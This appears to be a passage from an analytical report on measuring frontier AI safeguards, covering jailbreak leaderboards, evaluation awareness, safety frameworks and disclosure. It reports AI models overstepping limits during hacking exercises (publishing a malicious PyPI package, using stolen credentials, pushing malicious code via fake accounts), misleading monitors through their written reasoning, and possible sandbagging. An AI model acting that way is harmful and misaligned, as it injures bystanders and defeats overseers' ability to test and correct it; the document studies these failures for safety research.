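The automated judge's errors are a bigger concern for results in individual areas than for the overall ranking of models. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and, after rechecking the disagreements, found that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. In biology it missed 33%. By the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The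 judge's errors could therefore partly explain why no universal biological jailbreaks were found on Grok and Gemini, but they are probably not the whole explanation. The judge also missed 27% of the successes in explosives, which would keep even a perfect jailbreak below 75%, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks there. Presumably the judge misses a smaller share of successes when an attack works well.

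FAR.AI reported the judge's errors by model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. But the sample used earlier Claude and GPT models and contained no successful jailbreaks of either. So nobody knows how many successful jailbreaks the judge would miss on the models that did best.

The evidence for absolute safety is much weaker. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, which it says can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Two days before FAR.AI's launch, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers had got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because a model can comply with some requests in a longer conversation even if no single fixed attack works on three-quarters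 of them.

FAR.AI drew the same distinction when it turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks should reliably get practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. A model that fails has a weakness that other developers already know how to fix, while the announcement describes passing as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, so even a minimum standard is useful. Regulators could adopt one, though a pass will mean less once developers have trained against the published list.

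### Newer models and older rankings

A test can't rank the best models if they all pass it without a failure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* still distinguishes them because it reports the chance that a single attempt to break a model succeeds. Its test items are private so that developers can't train on them. The table gives its results for three models added in November 2026.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
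|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On the chemical test, a single attempt is about four times as likely to break Neon as Astra. The gap matters less against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 100 of them would have a 76% chance of breaking Astra and an over 99% chance of breaking Neon.

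Gray Swan also runs public contests, and the one in late November drew 4,508 people and 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, broke any model. A rate per message therefore averages over people of very different skill, and a real attacker could be far better or worse than average. Gray Swan sells safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need them.

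None of these newer models was available when FAR.AI ran the tests in its technical report. FAR.AI plans to add models as they come out, but a new version can quickly change a developer's position. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High was third with a score of 93.3, and Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting was seventh with 92.3. A one-point difference is too small to show that Grok had become the safer of the two. Still, anyone choosing a model that autumn based on Grok 4.5's last place would have been relying on a result for a different system.

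A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' answers to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most scores barely changed between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

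## Failures that harmful requests do not reveal

Augmentation search estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a harmful request. This estimate cannot be used to calculate how likely the model is to take a harmful action during an ordinary task, which is the concern with misalignment.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests might also make it more careful in general, but one model from 2026 suggests that the two are at most loosely related. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in its leaderboard tests, but Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, broke into a real company's systems during a test. Someone who had read only the leaderboard would have had no warning of the break-in, although the comparison is imperfect because Fable 5's classifiers probably contributed to its jailbreak score.

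### What Mythos 5 did during a hacking exercise

Developers measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth.

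Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access and was given no limits on where it could look. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercise knew. The model found a page in the fictional company's documents that told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

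Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it could see was a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

Augmentation search would not have measured this failure. The tester wanted a legitimate exercise, so the model was right to take part. A judge that separates refusals from compliance would have scored a run that stayed inside the exercise the same as one that attacked a bystander. Scrambling the spelling of the instructions would not have changed whether the targets were real. The harm also came many steps into a run that lasted hours, whereas Best-of-N scores a single reply to each attempt.

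Anthropic had switched off its classifiers, as is usual in tests of hacking ability, though the model kept its safety training. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have prevented the incident by blocking the whole exercise. The classifiers would have less to detect in ordinary programming work. In simulated software, data and infrastructure tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs.

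### Changing the facts instead of the wording

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also described two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

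The researchers changed their minds after replaying the runs. They restarted each model from a chosen point, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model, Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In unedited replays, it went on to access the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a business several years old left the rate at about 67%. A banner saying access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore responded to being told to keep out, but hardly at all to evidence that the company was real.

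These experiments keep the task the same and change the facts of the situation, whereas augmentation search changes only the wording of a request. Changing the facts is more useful for studying misalignment because the same action can be acceptable in a simulation and harmful outside it. However, researchers need a transcript of the failure before they can start editing it.

### Automated audits

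Audits are meant to find such failures in advance. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits. A researcher describes a scenario, and an auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools while the target model works through the scenario over many turns. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool now has more than 170 built-in scenarios, and Meridian Labs develops it with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

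After the incidents, Anthropic used an internal version to recreate parts of them. One scenario was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Another scenario gave models programming tasks they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the test environment's boundary.

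| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across these tests, but Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate on the programming tasks. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Eight models are too few to conclude much, but this result is a reason not to treat misalignment as a single quantity. If one kind of reckless behaviour predicts another this poorly, a jailbreak score is unlikely to predict either.

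A third scenario copied parts of an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This version served as a positive control. Its attacks show that the scenario can elicit the behavior, which makes the absence of attacks by the production models stronger evidence.

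The percentages don't estimate how often these models cause harm in ordinary use, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. Like any list of attacks, the audits can also miss failures that appear only in situations nobody has tested. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe because nobody had tried an exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

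A model's written reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

### When a model recognises a test

Audits and augmentation searches both assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a 2025 study that used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were good at identifying tests.

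Suppose a model does harm at rate $h_1$ when it takes a situation for a test and at rate $h_0$ when it takes it for real. It takes a share $r_T$ of the test runs for tests, and a share $r_D$ of its real work. If nothing else differs between testing and real use, the measured rate of harm minus the real one is

$$(r_T-r_D)(h_1-h_0)$$

More test runs don't close the gap between a model's failure rate in tests and its failure rate in real use. Suppose a model never does harm in runs it classifies as tests and does harm in 1% of the others. If it correctly classifies 95% of tests and misclassifies 5% of real work as tests, it does harm in 0.05% of tests and 0.95% of real work. A tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of seeing no failures, and the rule of three would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%, less than a third of the real rate. A million runs would only give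 a very precise estimate of the 0.05% rate.

The error disappears if the model finds tests as convincing as real work, or if recognising a test doesn't change its behaviour. Researchers have some evidence on both.

Tests are still easy to distinguish from real work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored audits on how well they passed for real use. Giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%, while a perfect imitation would presumably score about 50%. The rate at which models cheated did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring, though the improved audits may not have been convincing enough to reveal a difference.

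Recognising a test does affect some of a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes an experiment on covert behaviour, in which a model hides what it is doing. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers deleted reasoning in which the model recognised a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. Neither edit accounted for all of the behaviour, perhaps because deleting the visible reasoning leaves some of the recognition in place.

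Newer models are not necessarily easier to test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognizing when it was being tested, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, from 2026, appears to be more aware of being tested than Opus 4.6. Researchers often measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions the test in its reasoning, but this misses cases where the model recognizes the test without writing that down. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

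Recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is, but it probably makes Mythos 5 look more dangerous. In the recreated hacking exercise, Anthropic found that every run with a severely harmful action included a claim that something was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. So $h_1$ may be higher than $h_0$ for this model, and a test it correctly recognises would overstate the danger. But the real incident happened because the model also described the actual internet as a simulation. Since the error can have either sign, a tester can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

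### A disagreement about improvement

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models have done better in tests based on another incident. AISI had run hacking exercises with internet access deliberately switched on, and AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval.

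Both organisations later found much less of this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic has some separate evidence for its explanation. It took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. On a 1-to-10 scale, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. But the scores come from simulated audits, so they too could have been affected by the models recognizing a test. Repeating the same audits wouldn't settle the dispute. Experiments that add or remove signs of a test, or records of what the models do in real work, would be more informative.

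### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also hide an ability by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that company policies and proposed regulations often impose restrictions when a model shows dangerous capabilities on a benchmark. Sandbagging could therefore keep the restrictions from applying.

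In an augmentation search, sandbagging would look like a successful jailbreak with a useless answer. The jailbreak tax, which compares a model's accuracy with and without a jailbreak, might not reveal it either, because the comparison would show no drop in accuracy if the model held back both times.

Testing for sabotage has a similar difficulty. AISI tested three Claude models for signs that they would sabotage safety research and found none, but it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. Finding no sabotage in tests of such a model would be very weak evidence that it would never attempt any.

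### Does garbled text look like a test?

A model might recognize an augmented request as a test, because few ordinary users write with random capitals and scrambled letters. This is conjecture, as there seems to be no published measurement of it.

A model that suspects a test might refuse more firmly, or it might comply because it expects no real harm. An attacker who sends the same garbled text gives the model the same reason for suspicion, so the measured attack success rate may still describe misuse by that attacker fairly well. It would be a worse guide to how the model responds to people who ask in normal English, and worse still to how it behaves when nobody is attacking it.

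A researcher could check whether garbling affects recognition by sending the same requests in clean and garbled form and measuring how often the model identifies each as a test. To learn whether recognition affects the answer, they would also have to insert and remove the recognition, as in the experiment on covert behaviour.

### METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Part of the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

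In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

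The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the company's feedback led to minor changes but did not change the conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, even if their alignment stays the same. The reassurance also depends on measuring capabilities accurately, and a sandbagging model would look less capable than it is.

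## How test results enter deployment decisions

No single test can establish that a model is safe to deploy. Safety depends partly on what the model could do if someone misused it, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept. The leading AI companies have published their procedures for making this decision, usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework.

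Most of the frameworks follow the same sequence. The company sets a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model has reached the threshold, the company must have safeguards against misuse before release. Red-teamers attack those safeguards, and senior staff then decide whether to launch the model, restrict it, fix it or wait.

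### Three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. For a High model, staff list the ways severe harm could happen and choose safeguards for each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough. A Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's involvement, and the board can reverse the decision.

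Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before an external release. The company concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

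According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is less firm and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their safeguards are difficult to get around reliably. Anthropic itself plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. That is a modest standard, since members of the public found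 a universal jailbreak for an early version of those classifiers within a week.

None of the three companies publishes a maximum ASR for release, or the starting odds and losses from error that Kaur's release rule needs. All three take into account what competitors have done. Google DeepMind considers whether a public model with similar abilities has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. At Anthropic, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on such comparisons. The same test result for the same model could therefore be acceptable one year and not the next.

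The whole sequence depends on noticing that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treats any single capability test as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) gives an example from 2024, when it found that some of its capability tests had left out basic techniques such as sampling several answers and keeping the best.

### How OpenAI released Astra

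GPT-6 Astra went through these steps in about a month. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and tested its safeguards more heavily.

OpenAI was already dealing with the incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned training run, which OpenAI restarted on August 28. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was Critical, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It released Astra two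 days later, initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

Test results changed a release, which had not happened in any of the six older exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. But a capability finding and a security incident caused the delay. The jailbreak results, including the 91.5% refusal rate, came later as part of the case for going ahead with the release.

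Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The 2025 text requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but its examples of safeguards cover only the High level. OpenAI paused some of the work and continued the rest under new controls. Those controls may have been the missing standard, but the August and September announcements list measures without defining how well they have to work, and in August OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework.

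### What system cards report

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. Some of the results in Astra's card are more useful to readers than others.

The most completely reported test is one by Gray Swan of instructions hidden in material that the model reads. OpenAI gives the number of attacks (1,810), the limit on attempts (15 per scenario) and the estimated success rate within that limit (8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol). Fifteen attempts is a low limit. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts against Astra would succeed at least once about 45% of the time, though the real figure is probably lower because some scenarios are harder than others.

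For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. The model passes at $n$ attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, so the score is one minus ASR@N. For its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI reports refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals. The 91.5% in the earlier announcement came without the number of requests or attempts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or estimate the result for more attempts.

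OpenAI revised the card's misalignment section six days after publication to emphasise that finding no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

### A misuse safety case with invented numbers

A developer can argue for releasing a system without claiming that nobody can break it. OpenAI lists other claims that could support a release, such as that monitoring will stop misuse before it does too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. It suggests measuring how much red-teamers have to spend per success, how much misuse the monitors catch, how many accounts a red-teamer can open undetected, and how long the company takes to fix a new jailbreak.

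A safety case built on such measurements might have four premises:

1. Finding a jailbreak takes a long time.
2. The company usually bans attackers before they find one.
3. When someone does find one, the company repairs the flaw before they can finish what they are doing.
4. Even an attacker who finishes will rarely cause severe harm that they couldn't have caused without the model.

Suppose $A$ serious attackers try each year. Finding a jailbreak takes $a$ days of work on average, and a ban comes after $b$ days on average. If each can happen at any moment with a constant chance, the attacker gets there first with probability $b/(a+b)$. The attacker then needs the jailbreak to keep working for $w$ days, while the company repairs it after $r$ days on average. If the attacker finishes, the chance of severe harm is $h$. The expected number of severe harms per year is

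$$H=A\cdot\frac{b}{a+b}\cdot e^{-w/r}\cdot h$$

Suppose 100 attackers a year try to jailbreak a model. Finding a jailbreak takes an attacker 38 days on average, and the company bans attackers after an average of 2 days, so each has a 5% chance of success and about five a year will succeed. An attacker then needs 20 days to finish the harmful work, but the company repairs jailbreaks after an average of 5 days, so there is only a 1.8% chance that a jailbreak keeps working long enough. If finished work has a 1% chance of causing severe harm, the expected number of severe harms is about 0.0009 a year, or one in 1,100 years. A system with this risk passes if the company accepts one severe harm in 1,000 years, even though attackers break it every few months.

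The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected rate of severe harm |
|---|---|
| None | one in 1,100 years |
| Bans take 4 days instead of 2 | one in 570 years |
| Repairs take 10 days instead of 5 | one in 150 years |
| Attackers need 1 day of use instead of 20 | one in 24 years |
| Finders share every jailbreak with all 100 attackers | one in 11 years |
| Attackers have the weights and can remove the safeguards | one a year |

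Every change makes the system fail. Red-teaming the safeguards directly measures only the 38 days. The company must get the other numbers from its record of past repairs, tests of its monitoring, studies of uplift, and intelligence about real attackers. The number of attackers is probably the hardest to estimate.

Sharing does so much damage because, in the original calculation, every attacker has to find their own jailbreak. Once one person posts a working method, the others can skip the 38 days of searching and the risk of being banned during the search. The failures also stop being independent, because all 100 attackers benefit at once if the company is slow to repair one jailbreak.

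Sharing could also make a jailbreak easier to notice. If sharing cut the average repair time to 2 days, a 20-day project would almost never succeed, and the risk would fall below its original level. But quick repair does little against attackers who need the jailbreak for only a day. With sharing, nearly all of them would finish within a year, and the company could expect about one severe harm annually. A safety case that relies on repair therefore works much better against long projects than against a single dangerous answer.

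### Models that anyone can download

Most of these premises no longer hold once a developer releases a model's weights. People who run their own copy have no account for the developer to ban, and nobody monitors what they ask. They can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing. If the developer later fixes a jailbreak, the fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it.

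The remaining factor is the harm from each successful attack. A developer of an open-weight model can argue that the model isn't capable enough to help attackers much, or that they could already get the same help elsewhere. The developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge, for example by filtering the training data, but then has to test whether someone could put it back. OpenAI treats a release of weights as a change that requires a new assessment, and recommends measuring the model's capabilities after retraining it as an attacker might.

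The attack success rate of an unmodified open-weight model is of little use in deciding whether to release it. It predicts what a casual user will get, but a determined attacker can switch to a modified copy. Google DeepMind allows an open release if the benefits outweigh the risks. That may sometimes be the right decision, but a developer can't reverse the release if that judgement is wrong.

### Government testers

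Some of the best evidence about safeguards comes from the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under a voluntary arrangement, both tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after release.

Anthropic gave the testers much more access than a customer has. They received versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, descriptions of the safeguards and lists of known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. If testers with this much help can't break a system, that is unusually good evidence that it is hard to break, but any attack they do find may be much harder for an outsider.

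The testers' universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. They also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic's account establishes that the flaws existed, but it doesn't report how many hours or attempts the testers needed, so readers can't use it to estimate how long an attacker would take to find them.

### What European law requires

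The EU's AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and Article 55 requires their developers to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began.

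A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. It lists red-teaming as a suitable evaluation method but sets no maximum attack success rate. Instead, as METR quotes it, companies that sign must define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Code and a similar California law. It covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might stop holding. In the invented example, one such condition would be an average repair time of more than five days.

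The law therefore makes companies test and explain themselves, but it leaves most of the judgement about what counts as good enough to them.

### Should there be a pass mark?

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes more uniform reporting. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, for each category of biological risk, and how often they block harmless requests.
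2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major version of a deployment separately, because safeguards differ between platforms and types of customer.
4. Specify how the requirements increase as a model gives more biological help, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how new findings change the assessment.
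6. Give vetted researchers access to capabilities that the public can't use.
7. Add other oversight wherever this access involves weaker restrictions.

The report also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several measurements into an overall grade. It acknowledges that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model and largely miss access controls and monitoring after release.

A fixed pass mark would make companies easier to compare and hold to account. At present, a developer that has spent heavily on a model also decides whether its own test results are good enough. If it had to publish the pass mark beforehand, it couldn't quietly lower it afterwards. Anthropic prefers arguments to fixed levels, but it accepts that companies may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. It thinks third parties should eventually judge whether a developer's case is adequate.

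The main objection is that developers will tune their models to the test. A pass mark based on replayed attacks would have given false assurance about Anthropic's safeguard on private reasoning, and it would also go out of date as attackers improved. Numbers in a policy don't guarantee a robust product either. METR noted that xAI's framework relied on quantitative benchmarks more than most, yet xAI's Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four models to break in FAR.AI's tests.

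These objections count against treating a pass as permission to release. They are weaker against a minimum standard, where a failure blocks the release and a pass leads to harder tests. FAR.AI presents its Minimal Standard this way. The tests would need private items and attackers that the developer hasn't trained the model against. A minimum standard for attack success rate would still leave out most of the safety case, so regulators should also ask for limits on things like repair time.

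### Reporting a jailbreak

A company can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers often have no good way to report one. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete reporting route for jailbreaks, and that the reporting programmes covering biological and chemical weapons required confidentiality agreements with no clear end date. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

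Confidentiality also distorts the public evidence. If a company can announce that testers found nothing but keep successful attacks secret, null results will make up too large a share of what outsiders see. Companies also grade testers' reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in calling a jailbreak minor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and accept reports year-round. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. They could also warn governments and other affected companies. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once, and publish how common jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

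This would address the problem of shared jailbreaks, particularly those that work on several companies' models. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends it reports of AI flaws. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already allows submissions without a confidentiality agreement. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could benefit from more outside testing. One risk of the proposal is that even a general description might help an attacker find the method before every company has fixed it. A waiting period reduces that risk but can't remove it for open-weight models, which never get the fix.

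### Checking the prediction after release

Monitoring after release tests whether the safety case was right. Google DeepMind may update a safety case in response to incidents, and OpenAI suggests using the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments as evidence about robustness. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic described retraining its classifiers on each new jailbreak and changing the model's instructions as a stopgap if a fix took too long.

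The check works best if the company writes down its predictions before release. The invented safety case predicts about five successful jailbreaks a year. If that prediction were right, the chance of finding five in the first month would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the company should stop relying on the case if that happened. It would learn very little from finding none, because the prediction gives a 66% chance of a month with no jailbreaks.

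If a company finds no attackers, its monitors may have missed them. It can test for this by having red-teamers misuse the product under ordinary accounts and counting how many the monitors catch. OpenAI suggests tests of this kind. If the monitors catch only half of the red-teamers, the company should assume it is also missing many real attackers, and probably a larger share of the skilled ones.

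When monitoring contradicts the safety case, the company can tighten its classifiers, restrict access or take the model offline. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 only after the US government imposed export controls. Few frameworks commit a company in advance to withdrawing a model voluntarily after a set number of jailbreaks, or when a repair takes longer than a set time.
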